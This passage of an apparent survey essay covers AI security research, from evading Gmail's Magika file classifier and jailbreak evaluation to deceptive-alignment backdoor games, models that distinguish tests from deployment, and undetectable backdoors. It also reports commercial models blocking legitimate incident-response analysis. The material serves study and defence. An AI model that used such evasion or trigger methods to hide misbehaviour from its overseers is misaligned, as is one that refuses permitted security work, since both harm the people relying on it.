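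They also argue that the white-box assumption gives the attacker the wrong kind of knowledge, because a deployed model is one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence first checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious behaviour, and only then examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them, and full knowledge of the content classifier would not help them pass the others.

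In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% described a system whose model and inputs were both open to outsiders, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% described one whose inputs were open, whether or not the model was. The query limits studied in research were also uncommon in practice. Eight of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues tabulated needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. An attack that needs 1,000 queries still works where the limit is higher, as it was for about 24% of respondents.

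These figures are shares of respondents and don't measure risk, since one widely used system with public weights can matter more than hundreds of small internal tools. The survey also counted only access open to anyone, not access limited to employees or customers, and about a quarter of participants left at least one access question blank.

White-box testing also has a justification that doesn't depend on how attackers work. If no change within distance r can fool a classifier, it doesn't matter whether a change comes from a gradient, a lucky guess or a dirty camera lens. Rogaway similarly defended the powerful adversary in the definition of a blockcipher. But this argument only justifies assuming that the attacker knows the model. A guarantee for small changes doesn't protect against a phisher who removes a logo, because the altered page is far more than r away from the original. The complaint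 about the attacker's freedom is therefore more serious than the one about the attacker's knowledge.

### Gmail's file classifier

Attackers who can't see a model can also build a substitute, make inputs that fool it, and try them on the real model. This often works, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that these transfer attacks are a weak test of a defence, since even the best typically succeed less than half the time. A success rate of one in three may still be enough for a criminal.

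In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of access on Gmail. Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every attachment, so a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send the file to the right scanner. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another file type can avoid the PDF scanner without having to fool it.

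Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so outsiders had white-box access to part of a closed commercial system. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Nasr and colleagues made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes in places, such as comments, that don't affect how the file works.

The demonstrated harm was limited. With Google's permission, the researchers emailed a malicious PDF only to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the .pdf extension first, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. The file still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the extension.

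Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defense that would let Google keep publishing a version of Magika. Retraining the private copy from a different random start reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain most of the lost success by training several substitute models and fooling all of them at once. Reading different parts of the file failed for the same reason. Adversarial training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to below 90%, and attackers who changed more than 15 bytes still succeeded almost every time.

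The repair that Google adopted scrambles the input with a single round of the AES cipher under a secret key before the private model processes it. Attackers who know the method but not the key have to train substitute models with other keys. Even with 512 substitutes, they had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

This roughly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and only a key is secret. But the key is harder to replace than a normal one, because the model has to be retrained on input scrambled with the new key. The figure of 50 bytes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because malware doesn't have to look like anything in particular and an attacker can often make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that byte counts don't capture an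 attacker's effort, and that attackers with very many queries could still get through. They aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

Athalye and colleagues would not count all of this as robustness. They wrote that a defence which makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has achieved nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues think the purpose of security is to raise the attacker's costs. They disagree mostly about how much harder a defence must make an attack. A tenfold increase in computing time deters nobody, whereas cryptography depends entirely on attacks needing more computation than anyone has. The Gmail repair falls somewhere between the two, but no proof establishes how much harder it makes an attack.

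### Whether to reveal a defence

Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a company should reveal that it has defended its model. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers and found that attackers generally do best when their substitute model and the target are both defended or both undefended. The error rates for the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were as follows:

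| Attacker's substitute | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the company announces its choice, it should defend the model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.4%. If the company keeps its choice secret, it can do slightly better by randomly using an undefended model 21.5% of the time. Both of the attacker's options then give an error rate of 36.1%.

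Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but the conflict in their results is tiny. Openness made no difference in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and in the other 11 the defender did between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points worse. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the defender did 0.18 points worse on ImageNet and no worse on CIFAR-10. Keeping weights and keys private made far more difference at Gmail than this kind of secrecy would.

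Their more important result is that transfer attacks caused more errors in defended models when built on a defended substitute. Earlier studies had used only undefended substitutes. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack of that kind added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, while one built on a defended substitute added 17.2. Researchers had underestimated transfer attacks almost fourfold, again because they had tested defences with an attacker who ignored the defence.

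### Robust to most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise between average-case and worst-case training. The classifier may fail on a small share ρ of the possible changes. For an input x with label y, the condition is

Pr[the classifier mislabels x + δ] ≤ ρ,

where δ is a random change of size at most r. Training then ignores the few worst changes, which are the ones that make adversarial training expensive and reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Robey and colleagues report a better balance on three image collections, with much less computation than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates a theoretical result from this work: in certain high-dimensional settings, probabilistic robustness costs no accuracy on normal inputs compared with the best possible classifier, while worst-case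 robustness does.

Control engineers had a similar debate earlier. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a worst-case design can be more dangerous than one that accepts a small, known risk. Engineers can sometimes find a worst-case solution only by assuming that certain possible conditions never occur, and those conditions may be more likely than the failures a probabilistic design would tolerate. The same objection can be made to the small-change attacker, because the guarantee covers all changes within r but no larger ones.

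Probabilistic robustness suits random disturbances such as camera noise, and attackers who get only a few blind attempts. It gives little protection against an attacker who can compute gradients. The simple classifier that adds and subtracts 3,072 numbers meets the condition for that photograph even with ρ set at one in a million, yet an attacker who knows the weights can fool it with a tenth of the permitted change. An attacker who doesn't know the weights but builds a good substitute model may do nearly as well. Probabilistic robustness therefore assumes a weaker adversary, and a company should adopt it only if that is the adversary it expects.

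### Cheaper expertise

The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected date from 2022. Their explanation was that attackers don't pay for skill when blurring a logo is enough. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expense lay in engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not in computing an adversarial example. In a 2021 evasion contest, the winners needed only 320 queries to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, but the work took two specialists 42 days. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that the tools for breaking defences already existed and that the work lay in adapting them to each defence, which they said nobody could automate.

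AI has since made this kind of work easier. For example, the AI-assisted cryptographic results of 2026 included adapting existing factoring software. Adapting a known attack to a new classifier is a similar task, and often a smaller one. The Gmail attack combined knowledge of file formats and gradient attacks, which Nasr and colleagues assumed would usually come from different people. An attacker with a capable AI model may now be able to do both parts alone.

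The cryptographic results come from researchers testing what AI can do, so they don't show that phishers have started computing gradients. AI also makes the simple tricks cheaper, and attackers have no reason to try anything harder where a cropped logo still gets through. But the argument that skilled attacks are too expensive to worry about was based on 2022 prices. A company that relies on it now should work out what an attack on its own system would cost today, particularly if it has published its model's weights or if attackers can easily train a substitute model.

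## Misuse of language models

Failures of language models are harder to identify than those of a phishing detector, where anyone can compare the detector's label with the page. Developers train language models to refuse help with topics such as weapons and malware, and add filters that check the user's prompt or the model's answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden content out of a model despite these defenses. To prove that a model resists jailbreaks, researchers first have to define which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are harmful.

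### Unlimited inputs and undefined harm

An attack on an image classifier had a simple two-part definition. The altered image had to lie within distance r of the original, and the classifier had to mislabel it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that neither part carries over to language models. The limit r was needed because replacing a cat with a dog, for example, changes the right label and so is not an attack. A ban on harmful output applies to every input, so the attacker can use any text and has no original to stay close to.

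"Harmful" also has no formal definition. Non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work, and an answer may contain dangerous text that the user already had. Researchers therefore usually use another language model as a judge. Many of these judges classify every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack that works on the model being tested can also cause the judge to misclassify the answer.

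Measuring a defence can become circular when the defence and the test use the same judge. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful answers, and the defence blocks every answer the judge flags. The defence then scores perfectly in the test, although it lets through the 10% of harmful answers that the judge misses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published defences, although most were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Defences for image classifiers had a similar history, but white-box attackers could test those by following the gradient. Rando and colleagues note that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, so access to the weights no longer ensures a strong test. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see almost no progress in the worst case.

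Some researchers think the new problem is simpler because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not give the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define or check that a model never reveals it. They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress study narrow, well-defined problems, as was possible when the attacker could make only small changes.

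In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to flag toxic language. They treated the numbers that each classifier computes for a text just before its verdict as the coordinates of a point. They then drew tight boxes around the points for 10,000 toxic texts and calculated whether the classifier would flag every point inside. Each classifier missed some of these points.

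The calculation is exact, but the boxes define toxicity poorly. For the largest classifier, a single box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues also can't turn a point the classifier misses back into text, so it may not correspond to anything a person could write.

### The 2026 security game

Villa and colleagues formalise the rest of the problem without defining harm. They write φ for a predicate that takes a prompt, its context and the model's answer, and returns 1 if the answer is correct, useful and harmless. The context is anything else the model reads, such as the developer's instructions or retrieved documents. They state that φ is "not implementable", meaning no program computes it.

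Their completeness game measures how well the system works without an attack:

1. The challenger trains the model in one or more rounds on data from the world.
2. An efficient algorithm B, which can read the same data but not the model, picks a prompt and a context.
3. The model answers, and the game returns φ.

The system is p-complete if the game returns 1 with probability at least p for every such B.

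In the security game, an adversary replaces B. It always chooses the prompt, and four flags give it further powers.

| Flag | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| see_model | See the model after a given training round; after the last round, this makes it a white-box adversary |
| inject_learn | Change the training data in a given round |
| inject_infer | Choose the context as well as the prompt |
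| black_box | Query the finished model before choosing the final prompt |

The adversary wins if φ rejects the final answer, unless the win is trivial. For example, an adversary who trains the model to believe that elephants can fly gets no credit when the model repeats it. The advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and a white-box adversary wins 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.55.

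Under this baseline, an adversary with only the inject_infer flag is in the same position as B, so it can't win with probability above 1 − p, and its advantage is never positive. Oddly, this means that someone who copies a harmful prompt from elsewhere and submits it without studying the model lowers p but doesn't count as an attacker, even if the prompt works every time.

The definition breaks down when p is 0. Suppose the filter that fails on one input in a million fails on the same input however the challenger trains it. Some B always submits that input, so p is 0. The baseline is then 1, no adversary has a positive advantage, and the system counts as perfectly secure. A reported advantage therefore means little without p. The value of p is itself a worst case over everyone who picks prompts without seeing the model, although Villa and colleagues describe completeness as behaviour without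 an adversary.

### What remains inside the harm predicate

Given φ, the game defines what the adversary sees, what it can change and when it wins, which is enough to prove results about systems made of several parts. Suppose one model writes answers that are helpful with probability p₁, and a filter judges their harmlessness correctly with probability p₂. Villa and colleagues prove that the combination satisfies both requirements with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.98, this bound is 0.97. Similarly, an attacker's probability of defeating the combination is at most the sum of its probabilities of defeating each part.

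The theorem requires a filter that is already good, but nobody can run the game to find out whether one is. A tester has to replace φ with people or another model, which brings back the problems with judges. The definition of φ also depends on who writes it. Villa and colleagues accept that a model whose designers wanted it to say that elephants can fly meets its objectives when it says so. Two companies that define φ differently could therefore run the same attacks on the same model and measure different advantages, each correct under its own definition.

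*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves the same gap. Its theorems bound the chance that training produces a system that makes a harmful event substantially more likely. The designer specifies the event, and the paper does not settle whether it is the right one. This division of labour is reasonable, but the designer's choice limits how useful such a guarantee can be.

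### Confidential training data and useful models

Villa and colleagues also claim that existing ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with usefulness. They use a membership game in which the adversary supplies n − 1 training records and two candidates for the nth. The challenger trains on the n − 1 records and one of the candidates, and the adversary guesses which candidate was used. Let α be the largest amount by which any adversary's chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half.

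Now train a classifier to tell cats from dogs, and swap the labels in its training data one record at a time. Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most 2α, since otherwise the adversary could detect it. After n swaps, every label is reversed, and a good classifier has to call cats dogs. If its accuracy is p in both cases, the probability that it says "cat" for a cat has fallen from p to 1 − p. So 2p − 1 ≤ 2nα, or

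p ≤ ½ + nα.

The argument assumes that the training method works equally well whatever the labels mean.

With 1,000 records and an α of one in a billion, the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 50.0001%, so it is useless. But with α = 0.001, the limit is 150%, which rules out nothing. Usefulness therefore conflicts with the negligible advantage that cryptographers usually demand. Differential privacy drops that demand for the same reason and allows an α of up to 0.23 when ε = 1, so the proof doesn't establish a fundamental conflict between privacy and usefulness.

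Villa and colleagues themselves call it overkill to treat every record as confidential. A developer could remove the confidential records before training, handle them differently during training, or have φ reject answers that reveal them. Each option requires someone to define another predicate, one that recognises confidential information.

### Limits on filtering

Even a precisely defined φ may have no perfect filter. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text and a policy that forbids a fixed set of texts. They prove that an error-free filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. Some policies have no such algorithm. For example, no algorithm can determine what an arbitrary program will do, so a ban on programs with certain effects can't have a perfect filter. Any filter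 that blocks every forbidden program also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

This doesn't apply directly to deployed models, because their answers have a maximum length. The number of possible answers is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as a list. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of a thousand tokens, so the practical question is whether an efficient filter exists.

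In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and their source takes about as long to run as the innocent one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that take little work to seal but at least a set amount of computation to open.

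Ball and colleagues argue that a filter normally has to use less compute than the model. Otherwise a company could replace the untrusted model with the filter's technology, and it would also have to ask whether it could trust such a powerful filter. They prove related results for stronger filters under other conditions.

| Filter examines | Filters that fail | Further condition | Cryptographic assumption |
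|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | The model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | The attacker uses a public key associated with the model | Public-key encryption |
| Answers | Any that run in polynomial time, even with more time than the model | The proof chooses the test of harm as well as the model | Time-lock puzzles |

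Villa and colleagues object to the result about answers because its adversary may change the definition of harm together with the model. They fix φ beforehand in their own game. The objection doesn't affect the results about prompts.

All four results concern models shown to exist mathematically, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before, such as the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The 2001 proof about obfuscation similarly ruled out a method that works for every program but left open whether particular programs can be obfuscated. Here too, no general method of low-compute filtering can make every untrusted model safe, which matters to a company that buys a model it can't inspect. Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion, that filters outside a model can't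 achieve safety, doesn't follow for a particular filter on a particular model.

### Advice when the AI cannot tell who is asking

A perfect test of dangerous content would still not determine who should receive it. A list of weak points in a computer network helps its owner repair them and helps an intruder get in. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, published in October 2026, models this as a contest between a defender and an attacker. Both know the payoffs, but neither can necessarily work out its best strategy. An AI with unlimited computing power offers advice that both can read. The paper proves that these conditions can't all hold:

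- The advice lets the defender compute its best strategy in every contest.
- In at least one contest, the advice leaves the attacker unable to compute its own best strategy.
- The AI gives both the same advice, because it can't tell them apart.

Anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve. If the attacker couldn't have found its strategy alone, any two of the conditions are compatible. For example, an AI that says nothing satisfies the last two.

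The theorem is less bleak than it sounds. It applies only to an AI that helps in every contest, and it counts the attacker's ability to compute a strategy as harm even if the defender loses nothing. In these contests, the defender's best strategy guarantees a minimum average result however well the attacker plays. A defender who follows the AI's advice gets that guarantee, so the people most at risk are those who never asked for advice.

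The paper also considers players who lack information rather than computing power. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both, each gets half again, so the advice helps neither player.

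An AI can help defenders more by choosing which facts to publish than by publishing everything. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender guarantee a win, and in the other two it lets the attacker guarantee one. If the AI publishes everything, the defender wins half the time, the same as without advice. If it publishes only the facts that help the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time, even though the AI doesn't know who is reading. But real facts may not divide so clearly into those that help defenders and those that help attackers, and calculating the best selection can be computationally hard.

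Silence can also reveal information. In another example, the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, so it makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI trying to help the defender announces when the defender is strong, which deters any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which lowers the defender's payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff drops from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit to never announcing anything would avoid this.

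These models assume a single encounter and an AI with unlimited abilities, so they give no failure rate for a real chatbot. Real systems do have difficulty telling users apart. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models blocked its team from analysing material from a security incident and that the team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The paper notes that an incident responder and an attacker may submit the same malicious code, so a filter that sees only the code can't tell them apart. It also cautions that one company's report doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail responders.

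A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by learning more about its users. It can restrict a model to organisations it has checked, as developers have done with some of their most capable models, or have the AI ask follow-up questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker. But attackers will imitate defenders if the advice is worth the effort. A developer can also give everyone less precise advice, but competition discourages this because customers pay for useful answers.

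### Limiting what a user can infer

Both φ and an ordinary filter judge one answer at a time. Several acceptable answers may still let someone work out something dangerous, much as harmless-looking census tables let an outsider rebuild individual records. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish an inferential adversary from a security adversary, which wins if the model produces an answer from a forbidden set. The inferential adversary starts with prior beliefs about the answer to a harmful question and makes a Bayesian update after seeing the model's replies to k questions.

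If the adversary's belief in a forbidden answer changes from p to p′, the leakage is

p′ · ln(p′/p),

summed over all forbidden answers if there are several. A change from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, and one from 0.1% to 0.9% gives 0.02. The logarithm alone would be the same for both, because each change multiplies the probability by nine. Glukhov and colleagues weight the ratio by the final belief because an adversary who is 90% sure is much more dangerous than one who is 0.9% sure.

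Their definition limits the expected leakage to b for every prior in a chosen set and every choice of k questions. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over these adversaries but an average over the model's replies, which allows rare disasters. Suppose an adversary chooses between four options, and the model reveals the right one in one reply out of a thousand and nothing in the rest. The full answer leaks ln 4, or 1.39, so the expected leakage is only 0.0014. A small additive limit in privacy has the same weakness, since it permits publishing one random person's whole record.

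Glukhov and colleagues offer a simple mechanism that meets the definition. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is b divided by the largest leakage that any question could cause. If the largest leakage is 1.39 and b is 0.01, the system answers about 0.7% of the time. Honest users who ask about the same subject also get about 0.7% of the benefit.

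The leakage limits for each question add up if the replies are independent or fixed in advance. To keep the total for 100 questions below 0.1, the developer can allow only 0.001 per question, and at that limit the system answers about one question in 1,400.

A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An honest user can learn from a reply at most the sum of b, a term for how far the user's question differs from the harmful ones, and whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers. The limit therefore mainly affects people whose legitimate work overlaps with the dangerous subject, such as virologists, who could lose a great deal of useful information. It need not affect someone who wants help with a tax form.

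The trade-off applies to any system that meets the definition, but no developer could currently verify that a deployed model meets it. The developer would have to list the harmful questions and their forbidden answers, choose the set of priors, find the largest leakage over all possible questions, and know how many questions the same person has asked in total. The definition is more useful as a guide to testing, because testers can measure how much a set of answers improves someone's ability to answer a harmful question, instead of checking whether any single answer looks forbidden.

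### Policies for systems in use

None of these impossibility results gives a failure rate for a deployed system. Amer and colleagues say that theirs sets no lower limit on a filter's average error, and that a filter may be accurate enough for ordinary use. The adaptive tests of published defences and Hugging Face's experience are more direct evidence of what happens in practice.

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails resists every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how to find such prompts. Vassilev recommends that developers search for them continually, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when one gets through. The goal is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers can spend. This is similar to concrete security in cryptography, except that no theorem establishes how many resources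 an exploit requires, so a developer has to estimate the amount and revise the estimate as attackers' tools improve.

Amer and colleagues advise against rules of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. A policy should instead state a tolerated error rate, the distribution of use it applies to, and the adversary it assumes. A company could promise, for example, that its filter misses at most one dangerous request in 100,000 from ordinary traffic, and give a separate figure for a skilled attacker with a thousand attempts. Outside testers could check both promises once they and the company agree on which requests are dangerous.

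For AI agents that run programs, Amer and colleagues suggest checking actions instead of text. A monitor that can see and stop every action before it happens can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions, such as deleting certain files, without having to predict what the program will do. But the list may leave out a harmful action, and the method doesn't help when a person reads an answer and acts on it outside the system.

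## A model that may choose where it fails

A company that promises to miss at most one dangerous request in 100,000 assumes that only its users could be attackers and that its model fails only by accident. Some researchers worry that the trained model could itself be the adversary, behaving well almost all the time and misbehaving where that served a goal of its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to prove that a system trained with enough good data, time and network capacity will be honest in all but a small share η of cases. Its alignment team described a weak point in this plan in May 2025. Learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly spread over the inputs, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model could "strategically control the failures".

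### Random and deliberate failures

Suppose a system makes a million decisions with η = 1 in 10,000, so it fails about 100 times. Ten of the decisions are critical, and a failure in any of them would be a disaster. If the failures are random, the average number of critical failures is

10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001.

A system that deliberately places the same 100 failures can fail on all ten critical decisions and have 90 left over, yet both systems meet the guarantee.

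Lowering η doesn't help much until it is extremely low. Ten well-placed failures in a million decisions amount to a failure rate of only 1 in 100,000, and ruling out even one failure in those million decisions requires an η below one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low takes about three million tests without a failure, and those tests are evidence only if the system behaves in them as it would in real use.

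If developers can tell which decisions are critical, they can get a stronger guarantee by testing those more heavily. Suppose half the inputs in the test distribution are critical decisions. An overall η of 1 in 10,000 then limits the failure rate on critical decisions to 1 in 5,000, even if every failure falls on a critical decision. The guarantee holds in deployment only if the real critical decisions resemble the ones in the tests.

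A model also needs skill to place its failures on critical decisions. Suppose it recognises every critical decision but mistakes one ordinary decision in a thousand for a critical one. It then flags about 1,010 decisions as critical but can fail on only 100 of them without exceeding η, so on average it fails on one that is actually critical. That is a tenth as many critical failures as a model with perfect judgement would cause, but about a thousand times as many as random failure would.

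The model must also get through testing. Suppose developers retrain it if it misbehaves in any test, and they run as many tests as there will be real decisions. If the model can't tell tests from real decisions, its best strategy for misbehaving at least once in real use is to misbehave at random at a low rate. The best rate gives it an even chance of passing every test and an even chance of misbehaving at least once afterwards, so the strategy succeeds one time in four.

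A model that can tell test inputs from deployment inputs can avoid detection far better than one that can't. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't produce such an input, but if someone later publishes the factors, the model can check them with one multiplication.

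UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the cases a guarantee doesn't cover, and whether theory can bound the worst harm from an adversary of a given strength.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while it sees signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

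1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution 𝒟 of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, a random input from 𝒟.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on at most a share η of inputs from 𝒟.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

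The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and random examples from 𝒟, but not the other function. It only has to judge the input it is given, which is easier than searching a whole model for a hidden trigger. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f\* is a deceptive one.

Defence is possible only because x\* is drawn at random, in step 2, after the attacker has committed to f. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with every input equally likely. Suppose the attacker chooses the f that outputs 1 on input a. Unless x\* happens to be a, the only function in the class that disagrees with f on x\* is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender therefore wins almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the output is 1.

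If the attacker sees x\* before choosing f, it can pick the f that answers 1 on x\* and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether it is given f or f\*, the defender almost always sees a function that answers 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which the function answers 0. The two cases look identical, so the defender cannot do better than a coin toss, however much computing power it has. The same happens more generally if the attacker may choose the trigger, because it can swap the roles of the two functions.

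### Which functions can be defended

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of dη until it reaches one half. When η is about 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern is equally normal and flip the answer on one of them. The new pattern is as normal as the old one, so the defender can't detect the change.

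When η is much smaller than that, the defender can learn the function again from examples. It draws about 1/(5η) random inputs, labels them with the function it has received, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A sample of this size usually misses every place where f and f\* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. For d = 100 and η = 1 in a million, each sample has 200,000 examples, and Christiano and colleagues' proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 0.15%. For η = 1 in 10,000, each sample has only 2,000 examples and the bound is 15%.

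This is less encouraging for large neural networks, whose VC dimension is generally at least on the order of their number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, η would have to be far below one in a billion.

The general method also takes exponential time. A polynomial-time defence exists for every class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any chosen accuracy from random examples. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues proved this with an artificial class of random functions, and UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists finding a natural example as a central open problem.

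Decision trees come close. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check how many bits the tree tested. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and η, the share of inputs on which the two trees may differ, is 2⁻⁴⁰. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so a random input lands that deep with probability below 0.1%. On the trigger, the two trees reach leaves with different answers, and they also disagree on every other input that follows both paths. If the two paths had fewer than 40 tests in total, such inputs would make up more than η of all inputs, so at least one path has 20 tests or more. That path is almost never f's, because the trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed f, so it almost always belongs to the other tree.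 A defender who flags any input that reaches depth 20 therefore errs less than 0.1% of the time in either case.

Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make f\*, the attacker removes the information that determines the answer on x\* from the secret key, hard-codes the opposite answer and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender who studies f\* cannot work out the original answer.

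Christiano and colleagues call the random trigger "the flaw in the analogy" with deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model's triggers arise from its architecture and training data rather than a random draw. The flaw matters most for the learning-based defence, because if ordinary training produced a deceptive model, learning from that model's answers may produce another one. The decision-tree defence is based on how the function reached its answer, so the same idea may work better on deceptive models, but there are few examples of such defences. Developers can also inspect the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the obfuscation attack, a defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger.

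### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the defender the harder task of telling whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing a suspicious input. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company can then sell customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

The company can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only query the model. It adds a program that treats part of each application as a digital signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so the bank can't find one with any feasible number of queries. Seeing other customers' altered applications doesn't help. A bank that reads the model's code may notice the signature check, but it still can't trigger the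 check.

The white-box construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data. The company trains a network with one hidden layer as agreed, except that it replaces the random numbers that set the first layer with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. This backdoor is easier to copy because the company makes the same change to every application, so one example can reveal it. It also depends on a special type of network, and UK AISI lists finding a more general method as another open problem.

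These results show that a model can pass every efficient inspection and still contain a backdoor. They assume a dishonest trainer who holds a key, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) starts from an old trick for correcting programs. Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 2 + 3. Instead of entering 2 + 3 directly, the defender can pick a random number u, have the program compute 2 + u and 3 − u, and then have it add the results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many tries the most common result is almost certainly 5. The paper extends this method to models whose task is close to a linear or polynomial function, using only queries to the model.

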